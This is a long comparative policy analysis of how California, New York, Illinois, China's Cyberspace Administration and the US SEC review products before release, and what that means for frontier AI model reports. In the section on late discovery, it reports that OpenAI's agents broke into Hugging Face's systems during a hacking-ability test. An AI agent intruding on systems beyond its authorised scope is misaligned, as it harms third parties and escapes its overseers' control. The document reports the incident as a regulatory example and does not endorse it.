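A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. On a literal reading, it could relax a threshold, release a model that the old framework would have blocked, and only then publish the new version, within the 30 days. In the meantime, it would still have to avoid misleading anyone about its compliance.

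California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The prohibition covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones, so a smaller company faces no fine under the law for a false statement.

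New York's version is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Unlike California, New York has a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the department can make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could use this power to ask for more detailed reports, but probably not to make developers wait for permission.

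The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, in effect sets up a register of developers. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and includes nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day.

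The Illinois law is distinctive in requiring a yearly independent audit, which begins in 2028. The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* omits this and describes the audit as the late part of a law that mostly applies from 2027. During 2027, developers will therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice the same companies already need one in California.

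| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model report | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later | Online, by release | Online, by release | Online, by release |
| Who checks | The AI Office may investigate | No duty to check | Office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law | Private auditor, yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for misleading replies to a formal request | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

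In the three states the attorney general enforces these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California has no such express rule and lets certain employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Someone who thinks a transparency report is wrong can tell the attorney general, but has no right to delay the release. (Bills in Congress could override these state laws.)

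### The bars on release that lawmakers dropped

Two earlier bills would have gone further. One was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but it would not have required an official to approve each release. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued them for judging wrongly.

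*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics attacked the bill for creating new liability for harm caused by AI, requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, and making cloud computing companies check who their customers were. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 came out of the rethink that followed.

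New York followed a similar path a year later. The RAISE bill that the state Senate approved in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's and removed the prohibition.

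Her complaint has some force against a ban of this kind. There is no agreed measure of unreasonable risk for a frontier model, so a developer would find out whether it had guessed correctly only if the state sued after the release. Prior approval would remove this uncertainty. The two bills would have exposed developers to legal risk under a strict standard without giving them a decision to rely on.

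Illinois seems never to have come as close to prohibiting release. The General Assembly received another bill with the same title, SB 3312, in February 2026. Its synopsis lists frameworks, incident reports and penalties, but no such prohibition.

Legislators kept the documentation requirements in SB 53 and RAISE but dropped mandatory outside checks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks by the think tank CSIS, reports that in July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to include a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. The first version of RAISE had a similar duty, which met fierce opposition and was also removed. The paper concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while laws close to what companies already did were enacted.

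### How far California can check what it receives

California now relies largely on documents that companies write and assess themselves. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study from November 2026. They argue that a state may entrench ineffective rules if it regulates too early, but leaves people exposed to serious risks if it waits. To avoid this dilemma, a state can require companies to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

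The study concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. It does not claim that the state is ready to verify what it receives. It also treats some apparently minor choices as important, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, because early choices will shape the system for years. Some contributors have since joined organizations with an interest in the outcome. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

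*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is harsher. It argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's wording supports this view more than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the unredacted version or to test a model. The attorney general might obtain that version in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

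Whistleblowers may be the law's best check. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, who would know if a published summary left out an alarming test result. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. These measures don't help if the staff sincerely believe results that are wrong.

Another weakness of the quarterly summaries is that companies may file them even when nothing has changed, burying real warnings in routine paperwork. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports a limited law, raises this concern and suggests that the Office of Emergency Services analyse and share what it receives. That would take staff with technical knowledge, the same capacity that the Carnegie study recommends the state build.

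Illinois will fund verification differently, by requiring each large developer to hire and pay an auditor. The developer may not tie the payment to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor could catch a company that falsely claimed to have run a test.

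The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether that framework is strict enough. Audits are annual, so a model could be on the market for months before an auditor looks at the work behind it. A company that promises little in its framework is also easier to certify than one that promises a lot, which is a weakness of any law that holds developers mainly to their own commitments.

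The auditors' independence is another concern. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who sponsored a law on AI auditors, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Even if its fee is fixed, an auditor that wants another contract the next year has a reason to be lenient.

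Two California laws from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations". An auditor may not review its own earlier work or take a job in which another interest would be likely to impair its objectivity. But neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

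### Speed against late discovery

Notice-only filing is fast. OpenAI met the SB 53 deadline by publishing the GPT-6.2 system card on the day it released the models. Companies that already publish system cards have little extra to do, and a state without technical experts can introduce this kind of filing immediately.

This kind of law also leaves officials little discretion. California's attorney general cannot delay a release out of dislike for the company, or choose who gets early access. To punish a developer under SB 53, the state must bring a civil action and show that the developer broke a duty in the statute. Given the Commerce Department's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, that restraint is an advantage. The EU gives the Commission more discretion, but the Commission must give written grounds and hold hearings, and a court can review its decisions.

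The main objection to filing without approval is that mistakes come to light after release. OpenAI chose to let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. Under the three state laws, another developer could skip outside testing and publish an honest but mistaken report, which readers would first see when the model was released.

How much this matters depends on whether the developer can still add safeguards or switch the model off after release. A report on the day of release may well be enough for a model with modest abilities that runs only on the company's own computers. The case for reporting on release day is much weaker for a downloadable model that could help someone build a weapon.

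Filing after the fact also works only if the authorities learn of problems, and SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. An intrusion like this, with nobody hurt, would probably not have to be reported as a loss of control. Approval before release would not have prevented the intrusion, because it happened during testing. The EU and state laws address such cases mainly through their rules on internal risks and incidents.

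The attack nevertheless changed the politics in California. On 18 September Newsom ordered a group of experts to propose stronger laws, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). He asked them to consider a wider definition of incidents, independent verification of the frameworks and transparency reports, and auditors stationed inside the companies.

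The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under their proposal, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. This official proposal revives the shutdown duty from SB 1047, which CSIS had described in June as an idea that had lost support.

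The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law and decide whether a developer may release a model that fails the independent tests. If not, California would in effect require prior approval from a private organisation, and would need rules on how long the review can take and who hears appeals. If the developer may still release the model, the test results would be another document to publish, though a company would find a failure awkward to explain.

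## China's registration of AI services before launch

In China, a provider may not release a chatbot to the public until officials have tested it and are satisfied. Of the review systems now in force for AI, this one comes closest to prior approval, although the written rules call it a filing. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. It built this strict practice on an older, much milder one.

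### Two filings with different clocks

The older procedure, the algorithm filing, began on 1 March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a user's feed (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The rules cover services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they could sway or organise the public. The provider must file after launch, within 10 working days of starting the service. The CAC then has 30 working days to process the filing. It must accept the filing and publish a number if the papers are complete, or reject it and explain why if they are not.

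A provider that files on the last permitted day can therefore operate for about eight weeks before the CAC must respond. The rules don't specify what happens if the CAC misses its deadline, but the lack of a response does little harm to a provider whose service is already online. As written, the filing requirement is close to a notice-only one.

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, but does not specify that either must come before launch. Read literally, the article would let a provider launch a chatbot and file ten working days later.

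In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs what Chinese lawyers described as a "dual registration system". The lawyers had guided AI companies through the process and were interviewed from April to June 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise. A company first completes the algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If its generative AI service is open to the public, the CAC then requires a second and much harder procedure, the generative AI registration. One lawyer said that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow. The two tracks still exist, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

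| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI registration |
|---|---|---|
| When the service may start | Before filing | After the CAC accepts the registration |
| Deadline for the CAC | 30 working days | None in the Interim Measures |
| Effect of silence | The service keeps running | The service stays offline |
| Reasons for a refusal | Required if papers are incomplete | No rule in the Interim Measures |

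### What the officials examine

An applicant for the generative AI registration submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so the provincial office of the CAC can try the model. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to the central office, and some said outside agencies do the testing. If officials dislike the model's answers, the provider adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes several times.

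The state has published criteria for registration. A technical document from 2024 lists 31 categories of risk, including the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* notes that the document also sets minimum requirements for adversarial testing and acceptable levels of risk for deployment. In 2025 such requirements became a national standard, GB/T 45654, which *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* calls a de facto benchmark for registration.

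The review mostly concerns the content a service might generate. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus mainly on content, although the CAC had published nothing about what its testers do.

China's pre-launch reviews give less attention to the severe risks covered in OpenAI's model reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that the existing reviews could be extended to more severe, system-level threats, which implies that they do not yet cover such threats well. China took some steps in that direction in 2025. It amended its Cybersecurity Law in October, and the new article on AI, quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to strengthen risk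 monitoring and assessment. Official guidelines from September set out how providers should respond to AI emergencies. But Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year's changes, reports that these guidelines treat serious breaches of core socialist values as major incidents, alongside large data leaks.

The review also covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without registering it. This possibility is one reason Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for development.

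### What a provider can do while it waits

While its registration is pending, a provider can keep developing the model, let its own staff use it and launch it abroad. A provider that sells only to businesses may not have to register, but Bit Wise cites accounts that officials sometimes count products meant for business customers as public-facing.

A company can also reach the market by building on a model that the CAC has already registered, in which case it needs only a lighter registration with the local office. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a 2026 guide for companies, warns that many firms wrongly assume the model supplier's registration covers them too. Writing prompts or connecting the model to a company's own documents does not normally change the model's status, but a company that retrains the model so heavily that it becomes an independent model has to consider the full procedure.

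No published rule defines how much fine-tuning is too much, so the company bears the risk of guessing wrong. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI applications and made missing registrations an early priority. The Mondaq guide reports that officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase, though that total includes other violations.

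### No deadline, no refusal and no clear appeal

Scholars disagree about whether these requirements amount to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms merely have to register their security assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models". Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing, but the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan's for the generative AI registration.

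The 30-working-day limit does little to help applicants with the harder procedure. A company could argue that the limit applies to both procedures, because Article 17 refers to the 2022 rules that set it. However, officials can meet the deadline by rejecting the papers as incomplete, and if they miss it, the rules do not treat their silence as acceptance.

An applicant may never get a formal refusal. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, because a provider that doesn't pass changes its model and tries again. The provider must persuade the officials, and its service stays offline until it does. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes only successful registrations, so outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions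 that may never have applied.

Neither the 2022 rules nor the Interim Measures provides an appeal. But companies in China can sue public authorities under a general law, and the licensing law requires an authority to give written reasons when it refuses a licence. A company whose registration has stalled would first have to show that it is asking for something like a licence, or at least that the delay is an act a court can review.

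Chinese legal scholars disagree on that point. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025) argues that the algorithm filing should count as a factual act, which would probably leave a court with no decision to overturn. *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (王, 2023), a study of official filings in general, rejects that classification and criticises filings that work as disguised licences. Even a company with a good case might hesitate to sue, because the same regulator will review its next model.

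Outsiders have no formal part in the review. Article 18 lets users complain about a service that breaks the rules, but only after they have seen it.

### How long registration takes

The CAC now registers hundreds of services each year. It had registered 190 by August 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025. The latest official count, reported in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), is 1,245 services, including those added in September and October 2026, plus 955 applications with the lighter local registration. These figures count services, not models or companies. The CAC added about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026, so the review does not stop most ordinary products from launching.

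There is much less evidence about individual waiting times. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, written when the system was new, cites a news report that the wait was two to three months and that one employee was in contact with the regulators almost three times a week.

In June 2025 the Financial Times reported, in an article quoted by 9to5Mac, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was holding up AI products Apple had developed with the Chinese company Alibaba. Two people familiar with the matter blamed geopolitical uncertainty between China and the United States. iDrop News' *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China* adds from the same report that the applications also needed clearance from the State Council, China's cabinet, which was involved in the trade negotiations. Apple's service completed its registration on 8 July 2026, according to IT之家's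 *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). If the service was among the products submitted in 2025, Apple waited at least 13 months.

The two anonymous sources may have been wrong about the cause. But Apple's service uses Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen model, whose registration number contains the digits 20230901. If those digits are a date, the model entered the registration system long before Apple applied, so doubts about the model itself are a less likely explanation.

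China's rules could still change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a comprehensive AI law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023 but has not been enacted.

### Whether a veto gives control over what models say

American critics of prior approval use China as a warning. Loesel (2026) wrote *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* for the James Madison Institute when the White House was reportedly considering reviewing models before release. He argues that Chinese regulators turned a light registry into a licence by withholding acceptance, and that a US review could grow in the same way. A developer earns nothing from a model it cannot release, so the government could demand concessions. It might begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy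 on X". Loesel wants testing to stay voluntary.

The Chinese record supports the first part of this argument, since the CAC gained a veto in practice although no new text plainly gave it one. The second part fits less well, because political control was there from the start rather than added later to a safety review. The 2022 rules already required providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", and the Interim Measures always included the duties in Article 4.

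Voluntary testing is also weaker protection than Loesel suggests. Within two months of his article, the Commerce Department used export controls to obtain promises from Anthropic about future releases, though it had no statutory power to approve models.

The opposing view is that the law can constrain a veto by requiring published criteria, a deadline and court review of the result. Some Chinese scholars want China's system to move in this direction. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* recommends that the filing office have a clear duty to accept and check documents, tell applicants what to correct, and apply better review standards under stronger legal control. De Mooy's similar proposals for the United States go further, because she would let the developer release the model once the deadline passed.

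A firm deadline would probably have helped Apple. If a filing had counted as accepted after 30 working days without a reply, officials who wanted to keep the service off the market during trade talks would have had to object openly and give a reason. They could still have called the filing incomplete, so the law would also need to limit how often they can do that.

Published criteria and courts would help a provider much less if its chatbot criticised the government. China already publishes criteria, but "core socialist values" can cover almost anything, and a judge who applied Article 4 faithfully would have to side with the CAC. Officials could also keep this control without the veto, because Article 21 lets them suspend a service after launch if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. If China moved to notice-only filing, its chatbots would probably remain just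 as cautious about politics.

The veto makes the control more thorough, because the provider has to retrain the model before it has any users, and the public never sees the answers that officials rejected. But most limits on what Chinese models may say come from the content rules, and the lack of a deadline and of written refusals explains better than the veto how an application can stall for reasons unrelated to safety. A US law could avoid the worst feature of the Chinese criteria by limiting review to named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and constitutional limits on official approval of speech would make those criteria hard to copy. Reviewers would still have some leverage, even with a deadline, because a developer that expects to submit another model in six months has a reason to please them now.

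## Securities offerings that take effect 20 days after filing

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement that describes its business, finances and risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) checks whether the statement tells investors enough and leaves them to judge the investment, which makes its review the closest precedent for official review of a model report. By a law in place since 1933, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing. Almost all companies that go public let the SEC take longer, but unlike a provider waiting for registration in China, they can start the 20 days running whenever they like.

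### What section 8 lets the SEC do

Under section 5 of the U.S. Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not sell securities to the public unless a registration statement is in effect. Under section 8, the statement takes effect 20 days after filing, and weekends count toward that period. The law firm Davis Polk counts the filing day as day 1, so a statement filed on 1 March 2027 would take effect at 5:30 pm on 20 March. The SEC may choose an earlier date, but it cannot simply choose a later one.

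An amendment restarts the 20-day period. If a company corrects its accounts on 15 March, a new period runs to 3 April. Under the U.S. Code, however, an amendment that the SEC has ordered or agreed to becomes part of the original filing and does not change the effective date. The SEC therefore decides, case by case, which changes warrant a new review.

The SEC can keep a statement from taking effect by issuing a refusal order if the document is incomplete or inaccurate "on its face", meaning that an official can see the fault by reading it. It must first give notice within ten days of filing, by 11 March in the example, and offer a hearing within another ten days. A stop order suspends a statement that contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact, and the SEC can issue one at any time, even after the shares have been sold. Before doing so, it can demand the company's books and question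 its executives under oath, and a refusal to cooperate is also a ground for the order.

The SEC has to find a fault in the document, so an unresolved doubt favours the company. Section 9 lets the company challenge an order in a federal court of appeals within 60 days. Competitors and members of the public have no right to a hearing before the sale, though they can write to the SEC.

As written, section 8 is close to deemed approval.

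### Why companies give up the deadline

Under Rule 473, an SEC regulation, a company can give up the automatic 20-day effective date by adding a standard paragraph, called a delaying amendment, to its filing. LegalFix's *Delaying amendments* reproduces the rule, which treats the statement as filed "on such date or dates as may be necessary to delay" its effect. An amendment restarts the 20-day count, so the paragraph in effect restarts it every day. The statement stays pending until the SEC sets a date or the company files a further amendment that lets the 20 days run.

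Companies agree to this partly because they fear how the SEC would respond if they didn't. Davis Polk explains that they rarely remove the paragraph in normal times because the SEC might issue a stop order if it has not finished its review. Such a public accusation could ruin an offering. Manatt's *SEC Issues Interim Guidance as Shutdown Continues* (2025) adds that bypassing the review looks aggressive and somewhat hostile.

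A company relying on the 20 days might also have to fix its price almost three weeks before trading begins. Companies normally settle the price the evening before, when they know how much investors want to buy. Rule 430A lets them leave it out of a registration statement that the SEC's staff declare effective, but as worded the rule does not cover a statement that takes effect automatically.

A company that accepts the review can ask the SEC under Rule 461 to make its registration statement effective on a chosen day, and often at a chosen hour, so that it can plan around that date. The rule lists grounds on which the SEC may refuse, such as the lack of a genuine effort to make the document concise and readable.

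The SEC has also used its control over timing for purposes beyond disclosure. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle planned a clause that would have sent shareholders' claims to private arbitration, but dropped it after SEC staff signalled that they would not speed up the offering. In September 2025 the SEC announced that arbitration clauses would no longer affect its decisions on whether to speed up an offering.

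This arrangement is still milder than prior approval because the company can start the 20-day period if the SEC's questions become unreasonable. The SEC must then either let the registration statement take effect or begin formal proceedings, which a court can review.

### From first draft to trading

In an ordinary review, the software company would submit a confidential draft on 1 March and receive a comment letter from the SEC's lawyers and accountants about four weeks later. They might ask why the company counts free users as customers, or when it records revenue from a three-year contract. The company would answer each point in writing and change the draft where necessary. The SEC would then send a shorter letter, and perhaps another. SEC comments often lead to several amended filings, according to Kiplinger's *Government Shutdown Puts IPO Resurgence at Risk* (2025).

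The company must make its registration statement public at least 15 days before it starts its formal presentations to investors. Once the SEC's staff have no more comments, the company asks for the statement to take effect at a specific time, such as 4 pm. It sets the share price that evening, and trading starts the next morning. The SEC publishes the comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the statement takes effect. Outsiders can then see what the reviewers asked and how the document changed, which they cannot do for the 30-day voluntary review of AI models.

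Large, established companies skip this wait. Rule 462, set out in eCFR's *Immediate effectiveness of certain registration statements and post-effective amendments*, makes some filings effective as soon as they are filed. They include the general-purpose registration statements of "well-known seasoned issuers", a class the SEC created in 2005, mainly for companies with at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors. These companies already publish audited accounts and quarterly reports, and many analysts follow them, so investors learn little from a new offering. Readers can learn much less about a frontier developer's next model from its past reports, because the new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. Tiered waiting periods for frontier AI documents would have to allow for that difference.

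### Liability in place of approval

Under Section 23 of the Act, neither an effective registration statement nor the absence of a stop order means that the SEC has found the statement accurate or approved the security. Telling a buyer otherwise is unlawful. Journalists still often call the SEC's decision an approval.

A poor investment can therefore pass review if the company describes it honestly. The electric aircraft maker Beta Technologies went public in November 2025 with a filing that showed revenue below $20 million for the first half of the year and a net loss of $183 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Shutdown Stalemate Brings IPO Holdouts Off the Sidelines* (2025). Those losses gave the SEC no power to refuse the offering.

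Section 11 gives people a reason to get the document right even though no official vouches for it. If the document contained a material falsehood or omission when it took effect, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the banks that sold the shares and the accountants who certified the figures. Buyers usually don't have to show that they read the document or that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors, banks and accountants can escape liability for a false statement by proving that they investigated it reasonably and had good grounds to believe it. This gives each of them a financial reason to check the draft before the SEC sees it.

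Damages cover the fall in the value of the shares, up to the offering price, minus any part that the defendants can show had another cause. Navan, a travel software company, planned to sell about 37 million shares and priced them at $25, so the theoretical maximum would be roughly $920 million. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a developer that makes a false statement under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

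However, courts have narrowed the remedy. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Slack v. Pirani*, buyers have had to show that their shares came from the registration statement they are suing over. That can be impossible if older shares are trading at the same time. Paul Weiss' *District Court Dismisses Section 11 Suit on Traceability Grounds* describes a case against the shoe company Allbirds that failed because some employees could sell existing shares soon after the offering. Kasner, Musoff and colleagues (2026), in *Securities Litigation Trends to Watch*, expect more disputes over this requirement.

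Buyers can also lose in court if the company didn't know the missing fact. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled against investors in the drug developer Kyverna, who claimed that it had left unfavourable clinical data out of its offering documents. Bloomberg Law's *Kyverna Therapeutics Defeats Claims It Omitted Data From Its IPO* (2026) reports that the judge found the investors had not adequately alleged that the defendants knew of the data or could reasonably have discovered them. A similar rule for model reports would make a developer liable for hiding a bad test result, but probably not for failing to run a test it had no reason to run.

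### The shutdown of 2025

Congress did not fund the government for 43 days from 1 October 2025, and the 20-day rule continued to apply with almost no SEC staff available to review filings. The SEC (2025) had announced that its staff could not act on requests to make registration statements effective after 5:30 pm on 30 September. It sent home over 90% of its workforce and kept about 390 people, mostly for urgent enforcement and market monitoring, according to Carrier Management (2025).

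Companies could still remove the delaying amendment and wait 20 days. MapLight Therapeutics, a Californian biotech company, was the first to do so, on 6 October, and had to commit to a price of $17 a share. Three days later, SEC staff promised not to recommend enforcement against companies that left out the price information covered by Rule 430A, according to Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance* (2025), so a company could file a price range and set the exact price at the end. Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs* points out that a price well outside the range could still restart the 20-day wait.

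MapLight priced its offering on Sunday 26 October for trading on Monday. Romanek, in *Historic IPO(s) Price During Government Shutdown*, thinks that something like this had probably last happened in the 1930s, before delaying amendments existed. IFR's *Eight US IPOs poised to break through government shutdown* (2025) counts eight companies that had chosen the route by the end of October. Navan and Beta were the largest, and the others included the airline Aeromexico and the diagnostics company BillionToOne. In the blog post *The ‘Tricks’ behind a week of crypto ETF ‘Treats’*, CF Benchmarks, a company that sells cryptocurrency indices, believes that two investment funds run by Canary Capital also took effect this way, and observes that silence can trigger approval.

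These offerings don't clearly show what happens without review. MapLight had made its filing public on 19 September, before the shutdown, and *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025) takes this as a sign that the staff had few, if any, comments left. The staff had also warned companies to settle serious outstanding comments before removing the delaying amendment, so companies with such comments had good reason not to use this route.

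Most companies waited, partly because they wanted the SEC to confirm that they had answered all its questions (Insurance Journal, 2025). More than a dozen revised their timetables. Unilever postponed the separation of its Magnum ice cream business, citing the halt in reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block*.

When the SEC reopened in November, it had more than 900 new registration statements to deal with. Guidance reproduced in Morrison's *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (2025) let companies that had already started the 20-day period finish it. The October guidance had warned that staff might ask companies to restore the delaying amendment, but the new guidance dropped that warning, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government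 Shutdown* (2025). By contrast, many companies restored the amendment when the SEC reopened after the 2018–19 shutdown, according to *Government Shutdown Blues* (2025).

Share prices after these offerings show little about whether review would have helped. BillionToOne rose 82% on its first day of trading, according to figures in Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2025). By 21 November, Navan, Beta and MapLight were all below their offering prices, but new listings generally fell that week, including those the SEC had reviewed in full.

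An investor sued Navan, alleging that it had concealed a jump in its sales and marketing costs. According to KSF, a law firm that represents shareholders, the claim put these costs at about $95 million in the quarter that ended on 31 October, up 39% from $68.5 million in the quarter before. The shares fell as much as 63% below the offering price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Travel Platform Navan Misled Investors Before IPO, Suit Says*. KSF described the case as still pending in July 2026.

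A full review might not have caught this. The quarter ended just after Navan went public, so reviewers could not have seen its final accounts, though they could have asked in a comment letter how spending was developing. If the allegation is true, only people at Navan could have disclosed the problem in time, and section 11 is the part of the law aimed at them.

### The European rule on silence

The EU requires prior approval for the same kind of document. Under Article 20 of its Prospectus Regulation, a company may not publish a prospectus until a national authority, such as Germany's BaFin, has approved it. The authority generally has ten working days to decide, or 20 if the company has never offered securities to the public and has none trading on a regulated market. If the draft needs changes, the authority must specify them within the same period, and it then has another ten working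 days from when the company submits a revised version.

Under the regulation's express terms, a missed deadline does not count as approval. If the authority neither decides nor asks for changes in time, the company can appeal to a tribunal under Article 40, but it cannot offer the securities while the appeal is pending. The authority checks that the prospectus is complete, consistent and comprehensible. Its approval is not an endorsement of the company, and neither is effectiveness in the United States. Those responsible for the prospectus are liable under national law for false information in it.

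| | Section 8 alone | With a delaying amendment | EU prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence by the reviewer | The offering may proceed | The offering waits | The offering waits |
| Time limit | 20 calendar days | None, unless the company starts the 20 days | 10 or 20 working days per draft |
| The company's remedy | Appeal against an order | Start the 20 days | Appeal against a refusal or against silence |

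If a shutdown had closed a European authority for 43 days, no new prospectus would have been published. Investors would have had more protection, but sound companies could have avoided the delay only by suing.

### From prospectuses to model reports

A regulator of frontier AI could borrow several of these rules with little change. It could publish its comment letters after release, with dangerous details removed. It could also adopt the rule on agreed amendments. After SecureBio's tests exposed the weak safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra, a reviewer with that power could have accepted the repaired version without a new waiting period. The reviewer could still have required one if OpenAI had made the model more capable.

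A larger change would be to make executives who sign a model report, and outside evaluators who let the developer cite their results, legally liable unless they had checked the claims with reasonable care. Evaluators might then refuse to endorse weak evidence. Small organisations might also stop testing models altogether, because they could not afford to lose a single case.

But section 11 works because the harm is financial. An investor cannot lose more than the price of the shares, a court can calculate the loss, and the company has just received the money it might have to pay back. A person injured in a cyberattack on a hospital has bought nothing from the developer and would struggle to prove that a false statement in a model report caused the injury. Damages after a large attack could exceed the developer's assets, and paying them would not undo any deaths.

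A regulator with the SEC's powers would have to let a developer release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, as long as the developer reported that danger truthfully. Investors who read that a company is likely to fail can decline to buy its shares, but the people at risk from such a model would have no way to decline. For dangers of this kind, the reviewer needs authority over the model itself as well as its description.

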